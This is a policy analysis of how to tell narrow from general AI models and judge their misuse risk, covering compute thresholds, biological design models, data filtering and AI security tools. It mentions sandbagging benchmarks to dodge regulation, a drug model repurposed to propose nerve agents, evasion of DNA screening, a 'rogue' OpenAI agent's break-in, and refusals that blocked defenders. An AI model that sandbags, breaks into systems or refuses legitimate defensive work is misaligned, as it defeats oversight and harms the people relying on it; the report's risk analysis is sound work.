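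A fixed compute threshold covers more and more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Regulators can't both raise the threshold to keep the number of models manageable and lower it to keep up with efficiency gains.

Training compute doesn't help much in telling narrow systems from general ones, because it measures the amount of training and not its variety. A weather model and a chatbot can both take 10^24 FLOP to train. The Commission's test separates them mainly by output type and through its exceptions.

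### Three other measures

Developers can instead test directly for dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum describes an experiment in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without, and testers compare the two groups' success rates. The difference is one term in the formula for net added harm, so it is a much closer measure of that harm than compute is.

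But the experiment does not measure how general a model is. Neither a weather model nor a weak chatbot would help the novices succeed, although someone could use the chatbot for fraud. Testers also find only the abilities they look for, and they can't begin until the model is trained.

Another approach measures breadth by counting the tasks a model does well. Uuk and colleagues describe a proposal to call a system general if it can do a certain number of tasks, perhaps ten, from an official list. The result would depend heavily on the list. O*NET, a database of occupations, has 19,500 detailed tasks but only 300 broader activities. The detailed list separates "recommending" economic policies from "advising" on them, so a system could get credit twice for the same ability.

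Someone also has to decide how well a system must do a task to count as capable of it. A crude autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, but badly. Benchmark scores can help set the threshold, but a developer who wants to avoid regulation can train a model to do poorly on the tests. The medical model might also fail a law exam as released and pass it after a day of fine-tuning. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model is narrow, though a high score across many subjects is good evidence that it is general.

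The amount of training a model needs to learn new tasks is a better test of narrowness, because it measures latent ability. Uuk and colleagues compare a face recognition system, which is no use without a picture of a face, with general systems that can learn a new task from a few examples. A developer could test for this difference by fine-tuning the model on several tasks unrelated to its purpose, such as sorting legal letters or writing simple programs, and training an untrained copy of the same network on the same examples. If the released model learns hardly any faster than the untrained copy, its weights hold little that is useful for those tasks. If it needs a hundred examples where the copy needs a million, it is general, even if it is labelled narrow.

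This experiment has weaknesses too. The developer may choose the wrong tasks or lack the skill to adapt the model well, and adaptation gets easier as methods improve. The experiment also takes more work than a multiplication, which is one reason the Commission preferred compute. A regulator needs a test that thousands of companies can apply with little effort, but a developer about to publish something permanently can spend a few days on the experiment.

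### Four hard cases

A *code model* isn't necessarily narrow just because it writes only programs, since programs can do almost anything, from running a payroll to breaking into a network. Files of code are also full of comments and instructions in ordinary language, and many code models began as general language models that were further trained on code. The Commission counts code as text, so a code model above 10^23 FLOP is normally general under its test, and most of these models would also be easy to adapt. The most likely exception is a small model, trained from scratch, that only finishes the line a programmer is typing.

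A *distilled model* is a small model trained to imitate the answers of a larger one. Suppose a developer trains a 3-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens generated by a frontier model. The formula gives 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a fifth of the Commission's threshold, and the guidelines let the developer leave out the compute that trained the larger model. Yet the small model may have many of the larger one's abilities. Compute is most misleading in cases like this, but a broad set of benchmarks would reveal any such abilities in an afternoon. If a developer instead distils a single skill, such as sorting customers' emails by subject, into a small untrained network, the result may well be narrow.

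A robot-control model may take camera images and a spoken command as input and produce only motor movements. If the developer built it on a language model, much of that model's knowledge probably remains in the weights, and someone could train it to produce text again. Under the guidelines, the developer must count the compute used to train any weights it started from, so the model may well exceed 10^23 FLOP. But motor movements are not on the list of outputs, so the Commission could call the model general only by using the exception for models that fail the criterion. Testing whether the model can be adapted to other tasks would settle the question more directly. A controller trained only on the movements of a robot's joints is narrow by any of these measures.

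A *mathematics prover* writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. If it has learned only from formal proofs, it is narrow like a chess program, even though its output is text. But many provers are language models with extra training in mathematics. Such a prover may appear to do only mathematics because a separate program rejects everything except valid proofs. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without that program, and it may then produce other kinds of text.

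### Choosing a measure

In all four cases, the origin of the weights is the best early clue to whether a system is narrow or general. A developer who started from a general language model should assume that the result is general too, unless a serious attempt to adapt it to other work fails. A developer who trained a model from scratch on something other than language can make the same attempt to confirm that it is narrow. For a developer with many models, the amount of compute each one used can help decide which to test first.

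The risk added by a release also depends on the model the system was built from. If a company fine-tunes a public model for medicine and publishes the weights, the model's general abilities add little risk, because anyone could already download the original. If the company starts from an unreleased frontier model, publishing the medical version also releases most of the frontier model's abilities, even if the company describes it as a medical tool.

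Even a narrow model needs a check for dangerous abilities, because its one subject may be dangerous. ESM3, for example, is a model for designing proteins. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude that it appears to fall outside the Commission's category because it doesn't generate human language, but they also think it could make several steps towards a biological weapon easier.

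## Specialised models in science, medicine and media

ESM3 shows that a narrow model can be dangerous, but most narrow models have nothing to do with weapons. Developers have published models that forecast the weather, outline organs in medical scans, transcribe speech and translate rare languages, and there is little sign that criminals have found them very useful. Other models are just as specialised but produce fake voices, fake nude photographs or designs for new proteins.

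### Narrow models that are hard to misuse

In 2023 DeepMind published GraphCast, a weather model, with its code and weights. It has about 37 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model, and it learned from 39 years of records of the global atmosphere. GraphCast uses the current weather and the weather six hours earlier to predict the weather six hours ahead. It then repeats the step, starting from its own prediction, until it has a ten-day forecast. In DeepMind's tests, GraphCast was more accurate on about 90% of 1,380 measures than the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, then widely regarded as the best in the world. It produced a forecast in less than a minute on one specialised chip, while the conventional method needs a supercomputer. The European Centre has since published the weights of its own AI model.

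A smuggler might use a weather forecast to learn when fog will cover a coast, but free forecasts already exist, and a slightly better one would hardly improve the smuggler's chances. Fine-tuning the weather model GraphCast would not help the smuggler either.

In September 2022, OpenAI released the weights of its transcription model, Whisper, and the code for running it, but not the training data, which was 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. In OpenAI's tests, Whisper and an earlier model both got 2.7% of the words wrong on a standard set of audiobook recordings. Across a wider range of recordings, including phone calls and meetings, Whisper got 12.8% of the words wrong on average and the earlier model 29.3%.

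Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, is easier to misuse than a weather model, but it doesn't help with the hard part of eavesdropping, which is getting the recordings. OpenAI warned that cheap transcription could help governments and others expand surveillance, since they could search thousands of intercepted calls without paying people to listen. A government that can intercept that many calls can also buy or build transcription software, though, and someone with a single stolen recording can play it.

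Whisper's mistakes are a bigger worry than its misuse. Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 1% of the transcripts they tested contained phrases that nobody had said. Hospitals that use Whisper should therefore check its transcripts, but keeping the weights private would not make the transcripts more accurate.

Medical imaging and translation models also carry little risk of misuse. TotalSegmentator, from University Hospital Basel, outlines 104 organs, bones and other structures in CT scans. Its average score for overlap with the reference outlines is 0.943, where 1 is a perfect match. These outlines are no use to a criminal, and the main thing to protect is the privacy of the patients whose scans went into the training data. Meta's NLLB-200 translates between 200 languages, many of which earlier software handled badly or not at all, and its average score was 44% higher than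 the previous best. A fraudster could use it to write to victims in their own language, but translation is only one step in a fraud, and the model helps speakers of neglected languages with school, medical care and dealings with the state.

### Fake images and voices

The best-documented misuse of specialised models involves images and voices. An image generator performs only one kind of task, although a large one would normally count as general-purpose under the European Commission's guidelines. Bengio and colleagues report that people use AI-generated content for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images. They add that many cases are documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is.

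The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, has published one of the few counts of such material made with AI. In 2023 it found that users of a single dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. The foundation warned that offenders could download everything they needed and make images offline, where nobody would detect them.

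Voice models can imitate a particular person from a short recording. In August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, a research model that generates long, realistic conversations. Within weeks the company found people using it in ways it had not intended and took the code down, but other people had already copied the files. In a fraud in early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fakes. Closed services can also produce such fakes, so the case does not show how much open models add to the risk.

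According to the European Commission, an EU ban on "nudification" apps, which turn photographs into fake nudes, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026. Regulators can enforce the ban most easily against companies that offer such apps to the public, and will find it much harder to detect someone who runs a downloaded image model at home.

### The drug model that proposed poisons

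Someone can also make a useful model dangerous by reversing its goal. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues described such an experiment in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Their small American company had software that generated possible drug molecules and avoided any it predicted to be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, they made the software favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules it predicted would be more toxic than the known ones.

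The experiment does not show that the software could give someone a weapon. The researchers made none of the molecules, so nobody knows whether the new ones would be as toxic as predicted. VX has been known since the 1950s. A poisoner would still have to obtain the ingredients, some of which governments control, and survive making the substance.

But the experiment shows how easily someone can repurpose a narrow model. The company had trained its software to recognise toxicity so that it could make drugs safer, and the software used the same ability to search for poisons. The researchers wrote that this kind of misuse had never occurred to them before.

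### Genome and protein models

Biological models raise a similar problem with more at stake, because a virus, unlike a poison, can spread. In 2025, the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, and its partners released the weights, code and training data of the genome model Evo 2. The model has up to 40 billion parameters and was trained on more than 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, according to *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*. Biologists use it to predict the effects of mutations and to design new stretches of DNA, for example when breeding crops that resist disease.

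Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria (Hindustan Times, *Silicon meets DNA*). *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (Aharony, 2026) reports that 16 of the 285 designs the researchers built worked. Bacteriophages do not infect people, and doctors may one day use more of them against antibiotic-resistant infections, but the experiment shows that a model can help design a working virus.

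Evo 2's developers had tried to limit this danger by excluding the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) from its training data. The model then did poorly on predictions about human viruses. The developers of ESM3 removed many viral proteins from the training data of its open-weight version, with a similar effect. Developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify publishing weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

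Later studies suggest that filtering alone is weak protection. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning could quickly restore the missing knowledge in some cases, and that filtered models may already contain some of it. Another team fine-tuned Evo 2 and improved its predictions about human viruses, but could not tell how much of the lost ability they had recovered, because they had no unfiltered version for comparison.

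Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own models with and without viral proteins. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins, especially at larger sizes, and about as well on most tests of other proteins. Fine-tuning the filtered models on viral proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance with a modest amount of compute. Larger models needed more compute to recover, so filtering might be a more serious obstacle in much larger models.

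The study covered one family of models and measured how well they predict features of viral proteins, not whether they could help someone cause harm. Even so, it gives developers little reason to rely on data filtering alone. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers or governments may also have to control access to the models or data. They did not release their own model weights, filtered data or fine-tuning code.

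### How many biological tools are risky

RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to identify the most worrying biological AI tools. Their 2025 Global Risk Index covers eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and predicting pathogens' properties. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the team found 1,131 tools through literature searches and expert suggestions, identified 367 that might be at the frontier of their field, and chose 57 of those for closer study. The team assessed how each tool's abilities could contribute to misuse, along with its maturity and availability, and combined the results into an overall score.

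RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools it assessed red, meaning that it recommended action, and over 60% of those 13 were open source. It rated another 15 amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

The team rated 23% of the tools it studied red, but this share can't be applied to all biological AI tools because the team deliberately chose advanced tools with a range of abilities relevant to misuse. The 13 red tools are only about 1% of the 1,131 it found, though some of the tools it did not score might also deserve a red rating. The ratings also took availability into account, which may help explain why so many of the red tools are open.

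Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which 3.2% have any documented safeguard, such as filtered training data or restricted access. The share is 95% among the frontier language models on the list and 1.4% among the other models. An earlier count in Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* found safeguards for fewer than 3% of more than 360 models.

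Many of these models may not need a safeguard. A model that designs enzymes for washing powder, for example, needs no restrictions. More troubling, only 2.5% of the models have a documented risk assessment. For nearly all the rest, outsiders can't tell whether the developers considered misuse and found no problem, or never considered it.

Compute thresholds would miss most of these models. The training compute that Epoch AI could find or estimate ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, well below that of frontier language models. Epoch AI thinks that progress in biological AI depends more on the amount and quality of data than on computing power.

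### Grading biological data by hazard

If data is the main constraint, governments could restrict the most dangerous data instead of the models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, graded by what an AI model could learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
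| 0 | Everything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics survive, move between species or escape detection | Users whose identity has been confirmed |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use |
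| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a *trusted research environment*, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their code to the system, and staff or software would check the results before anything leaves it. Health researchers already use systems like this for patient records, though not for training large AI models. An independent board would write the rules, and researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them.

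Additional restrictions would apply to an estimated 1% of biological data, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that these restrictions could even help open models, because publishing a filtered model is less risky if attackers can't get the data needed to restore a missing ability.

However, the plan covers only new data. Older data is already public, including, as Maiwald and colleagues note, most of the data relevant to protein models. The restrictions can therefore prevent only abilities that depend on data that does not yet exist. Bloomfield and colleagues think the most important data of this kind comes from experiments that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, because genetic sequences alone give too little information about how a virus will act in a living body.

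They admit that this is an assumption and that some models already predict a virus's fitness from sequences alone. If models can infer the rest from public sequences, or from the biology of distantly related organisms, restricting new data will achieve little. The early evidence is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models did well on a family of viruses only with data from that family, which supports restrictions. But Wei and colleagues found that filtered models may already contain some of the relevant knowledge, which weakens the case for restrictions.

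### Managed access and DNA screening

Developers can instead restrict the riskiest tools to people they have checked. Under a framework published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, developers rate a tool's risk, set different levels of access and verify that applicants have a legitimate purpose. OpenAI does something similar with GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, the company pays for vetted teams to use it for work such as disease detection and vaccine development.

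Some academics also withhold protective tools. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes a way to use Evo 2 to screen DNA from mixed samples, but its code and data are private, with access offered on request. This may be the right choice, since a screening tool can help someone learn what escapes it, but it also means that fewer laboratories can use the tool or check that it works.

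Managed access to specialised tools may also matter less as general models learn the same skills. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's latest models matched or outperformed specialised ones on most protein-design tasks, using only reasoning and ordinary programming tools. They were clearly weaker at predicting a protein's complete structure. Open-weight models may acquire the same ability some months later.

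Another safeguard applies when someone tries to turn a design into a physical object. Many laboratories order DNA from manufacturers, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer. This screening works whether the design came from an open model, a closed model or a textbook. But according to Zakaria, Microsoft researchers found that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software failed to recognise them, and the discovery led to better detection methods.

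RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore recommends several layers of defence, including limits on information and materials, monitoring that detects misuse early, and the ability to respond quickly to an attack and trace who carried it out. Each layer will sometimes fail, but an attacker has to get past all of them.

### What restrictions cost researchers

Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious use of Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to create a bioweapon "is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine". Restricting data or tools can therefore slow the people developing these defences.

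*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a researcher at the University of Virginia, applies the five data levels to research from the start of the pandemic. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus openly on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such findings to choose their vaccine designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research might have fallen under level 3 or 4.

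Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and want governments to lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. According to the post, this exception would be hardest to use when it was most needed. In January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread, and an expert panel would have had to meet and decide before the danger was clear. The researcher still supports the framework, but wants an exception that does not depend on slow deliberation. Automatically lifting restrictions for any newly discovered human virus would be faster, though it would also release data on some viruses that never threaten many people.

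Outside emergencies, restricting access to these models would mostly slow medical research. In May 2026 Biohub (2026), a biomedical research organisation, published a group of protein models that anyone can use. Its researchers used them to design proteins that attach to five targets important in cancer and immune disease, and confirmed in the laboratory that the designs worked. The computer search took days instead of the usual months or years. These are Biohub's own figures, and a protein that attaches to its target is still far from being an approved drug. But small laboratories could lose much of this benefit if they had to apply for access to every such tool, especially in countries where a foreign company or agency might not recognise their credentials.

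### Telling the safe models from the others

A developer can judge the misuse risk of most specialised models by asking how much harm is possible in their field, whether they produce a design or a prediction, and how much more work someone would need to do to cause harm with their output.

| Model | Plausible serious harm | Output | What a misuser still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Very little | Prediction | A crime that depends on the weather |
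| Speech transcription | Cheaper surveillance | Record of what someone said | The recordings |
| Image or voice generation | Fraud and sexual abuse | Finished fake | Almost nothing |
| Prediction of viral traits | Help with a more dangerous virus | Prediction | Candidate designs, materials and laboratory skill |
| Protein or genome design | Help with a new toxin or virus | Design | Materials and laboratory skill |

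The best place to start is the model's subject. If nobody could do serious harm with even a perfect version, as with weather forecasting, the developer can usually publish the model without much further work. This test will still hold when the model improves.

In a hazardous subject, a model that makes designs is usually riskier than one that makes predictions, because it leaves an attacker less to do. The difference is smaller than it looks, though, because someone can generate thousands of designs with one tool and use a predictor to pick the most dangerous. The toxicity experiment used this kind of combination. A model that predicts how a virus might escape immunity may need more caution than one that designs industrial enzymes.

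Image generators have already hurt many people, even though a biological tool could do far more damage, because a fake photograph is ready to use as soon as the model produces it. A protein design is only a string of letters until someone makes and tests it, and RAND notes that an attacker would face technical and practical barriers at every stage. Aharony accepts that biological models may add little to the risk of catastrophe if laboratory expertise remains scarce.

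The need for laboratory skill is also the least permanent of these protections. General models can already advise on experiments, and automated laboratories can carry out some of them. A developer who publishes a biological design tool because few people could use its designs is predicting how long that will remain true, and the weights will still be in circulation if the prediction is wrong.

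## Security tools

AI security tools produce code or text that people can use immediately, whereas someone with a protein design still needs a laboratory. The five main kinds of output, from roughly the safest to the most dangerous, are proofs and hardened code, patches, alerts, reports of flaws, and working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in.

A developer has to consider everything a tool can produce, whatever its intended purpose. A patching tool, for example, usually has to find a flaw before repairing it, and an attacker can use the tool just to find flaws.

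### Proofs and hardened code

Ordinary testing runs a program on many inputs to look for failures, so it can miss an input that an attacker later finds. A formal proof covers every input within stated limits. Someone states a property, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory", and derives it from the program's instructions in steps that a computer can check. Such proofs used to take experts years, so few projects attempted them.

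Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that many programs share, so one flaw can affect all of them. Smith (2026) writes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests important open-source software.

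Claude started from existing tests that each feed inputs to one entry point of a library. It turned the tests into precise statements that the program would not crash under certain conditions, and proved them for 239 entry points. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it fixed the code and proved the statement for the new version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software").

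A published security proof helps defenders far more than attackers, who learn mainly which attacks will fail. Users can run the proof checker themselves, so they don't have to trust the company that wrote the proof.

Attackers can still look for weaknesses outside the proof's limits. Anthropic's proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, in a simulated version of Linux. Tolmach and Klaus add in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a proof verifies only the properties someone chose to specify. A program that provably never crashes might still reveal passwords. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that writing the specification is harder for software than for mathematics, because designers can't foresee everything users will do.

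Google DeepMind has applied the method to Signal, a messaging app that many people rely on for privacy. In November 2026 it published a proof of the app's encryption code, along with the files needed to check it. Its AI agents marked about 1% of the code for people to review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

These proofs are safe to publish once the maintainers have fixed any bugs found along the way. The model that writes them needs a separate assessment, because a failed proof can reveal a bug, and an attacker could use the model to look for bugs in other people's software this way.

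Hardening changes a program so that outsiders can reach less of its code. Anthropic used Claude to look for such changes in 25 open-source projects, including OpenSSH, which people use to log in to distant computers. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that outsiders could reach 4,500 lines of experimental OpenSSH code before logging in, even though the feature was off by default. OpenSSH's developers fixed this in version 10.6, which put about 20% of the code out of outsiders' reach. Unlike a patch for one known flaw, hardening also protects against flaws that nobody has found or that attackers are keeping secret.

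### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best evidence for releasing tools that write patches comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the finalists' code and the full results. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, such as the file-transfer tool curl, and modelled most of them on past flaws. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

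A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program. It also earned points for judging whether security warnings were correct and for linking related findings. Late answers earned as little as half the points, and inaccurate answers lowered the score.

The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semi-final a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of them, all in Java programs. CyberScoop reported that they patched none of the real flaws in C programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

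DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task, but a task was much less than a complete repair. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, slides from the final, gives the figure as the cost of any one success, such as a triggering input or a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. A single user might pay less per flaw, since several teams often repaired the same one.

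To see how much the systems added to existing tools, Zhang and colleagues ran a standard *fuzzer*, a program that feeds software altered inputs until something breaks. Under ideal conditions, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The competing systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, mostly because language models could work out what kind of input the code required. Attackers already have free fuzzers, so those 22 flaws are a rough measure of what the new tools add for both attackers and defenders.

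The patches were less reliable than the findings. Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to two simpler coding agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's, though all had passed the automatic tests. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause. The finalists' accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%. The winner, Team Atlanta, reached 84%, and the team with 100% filtered its patches strictly. Newer models probably do better, but a developer who releases a patching tool should still tell users to review its patches, because a bad one can show attackers where a flaw is and leave it open.

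DARPA released four of the seven systems on the day it announced the results and the other three later. Most of the released code directs a language model but does not include one. Only one team used an open model it had fine-tuned itself. The others mostly relied on commercial models, whose providers can watch for misuse. Someone could connect an open-weight model instead, and the systems will find more flaws as models improve.

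Even so, withholding the code would have done little to stop a competent attacker. AI wrote more than 90% of the code for FuzzingBrain, the fourth-place system, so others could probably build something similar.

The systems remained useful after the competition. DARPA offered the finalists $1.4 million in bonuses for finding and fixing flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had earned $830,000 and found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Trail of Bits, which came second, adapted its Buttercup system for individual users. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, set up a team to maintain the tools.

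Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt these tools. Theori, the third-placed team, had signed agreements with fewer than five. Some companies thought their own staff were good enough, and others wanted help but couldn't get permission. Small software teams need a tool that runs cheaply on one machine, but the finalists had designed theirs for large clusters.

### Why patching delay decides who benefits

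A report showing where software breaks helps both the maintainer, who can use it to write a patch, and the attacker, who can use it to write an exploit. But the patch protects only the people who install it, and the attacker needs to find just one unpatched machine.

After someone finds a flaw, the maintainers have to confirm it and then write, test and publish a patch. The owner of every affected machine then has to install it. AI has sped up the early steps much more than installation. Publishing the patch also lets attackers compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong before everyone has installed it, as in the Firefox attacks that GLM-5.3 produced.

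In late August 2025 Citrix disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, equipment that many organisations use to manage access to their networks. Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws* reports that the number of machines exposed to one of them fell from 28,000 to nearly 8,000 in a week. Fewer than 200 would have been exposed after four weeks if that rate had continued, but the remaining owners often take longer because they have no security staff or can't switch the equipment off. An attacker who was ready within the first week still had thousands of exposed machines to target.

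Maintainers can also fall behind before a patch exists. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them serious. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck. A private backlog does no harm by itself, but the flaws in it become more dangerous as attackers get models that can find them too.

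AI models are quickly getting better at finding software bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs, which make software break a rule it should follow, often without crashing. Given only the source code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some models may have memorized bugs from their training data, but of the nine bugs that none of them recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. The tests also found 127 bugs that the maintainers apparently didn't know about.

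One result suggests that maintainers may get more out of models that find bugs than attackers. Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs when it had to work out the software's rules, but 20 when the researchers told it which rule to check. Maintainers usually know these rules better than outsiders, although anyone can read the documentation of an open-source project. This advantage helps the public only if maintainers run the model and users install the patches.

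### Alerts and the Hugging Face investigation

Some tools warn defenders of a possible attack or help them investigate one. Attackers can test their methods against a published detector, but this doesn't help them much with the break-in itself, so defenders usually gain more from its release.

Hugging Face needed a tool like this in July 2026, when closed models blocked its investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The company used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. At the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed security questions to an older model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had protections meant to block security work.

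The case is strong evidence that defenders need a capable model that won't refuse them, but weaker evidence that everyone should be able to download one. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, and Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2 if it had joined earlier. But OpenAI can't vet every future victim in advance, and a company under attack can't wait for approval. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant quoted by CNA, argues that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage when attackers have capable models. Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst, thinks AI companies should control who gets which capabilities instead of applying the same refusals to everyone.

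GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it did not refuse requests, which also makes it useful to attackers. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking part of the test.

A narrow model that only sorted computer logs would be safer to publish, but it might not have been enough for Hugging Face. According to CBS News, the refusals blocked reverse engineering, a skill attackers also use to work out what a program does without its source code.

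### Exploits and penetration-testing frameworks

A tool that produces exploits tends to favour attackers, because an attacker needs some way to exploit a flaw, while a maintainer can often repair it without writing an exploit. Defenders also use exploits, as when penetration testers break into a system with the owner's permission to show which flaws matter most.

Two openly released frameworks for AI penetration testing caused alarm in 2025. The first, HexStrike-AI, connects AI agents to existing security-testing programs. In early September, the security company Check Point warned that criminals were interested in using it against new Citrix flaws, and Check Point Research wrote that attackers "quickly tried to repurpose it". The OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, makes the stronger claim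 that the tool's use led directly to harm through unauthorised access.

But the evidence Check Point shared was mainly screenshots of forum posts by alleged attackers, according to iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*. People on such forums may exaggerate, so the posts are better evidence of criminal interest than of successful break-ins.

The other framework, Villager, came from Cyberspike, a China-based group. A user uploaded it to a public software library in late July 2025, and it had been downloaded nearly 11,000 times by mid-September, The Hacker News reported. Some of those downloads may have come from researchers or automated systems. Regalado and Rousseau (2025), in *Cyberspike Villager*, warned of a "realistic risk" that criminals would adopt it, as they had adopted Cobalt Strike, a commercial penetration-testing product.

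Check Point and Straiker, where Regalado and Rousseau work, both sell security products, so they have a reason to stress new threats. Straiker has since reported that a group called CyberCartel used Grok, Kimi and Claude models to attack Latin American banks. Claude is a closed model, so criminals do not depend on open releases alone.

It is hard to tell from these reports how much harm the frameworks have added, but the risk can grow after release because users can connect newer models. Anthropic reported that in its tests on flaws in Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

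### Three levels of access

*Asymmetry by Design*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a way to give defenders an advantage without publishing everything. It sets out three levels of access to AI security capabilities. Developers would *promote* lower-risk capabilities by releasing them openly and encouraging defenders to use them. They would *manage* medium-risk ones by controlling distribution and giving some defenders priority. They would *deny by default* access to the riskiest ones, with exceptions only for selected defenders.

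IAPS sorts capabilities by risk, but its levels can also be applied to the five kinds of output.

| Output | Who gains more from an open tool | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs and hardened code | Defenders | Promote |
| Patches | Defenders, if users install them quickly | Promote |
| Alerts | Defenders, though attackers can test against them | Promote |
| Vulnerability reports | Whichever side acts first | Promote if the tool adds little to free ones, otherwise manage |
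| Working exploits | Attackers | Deny by default |

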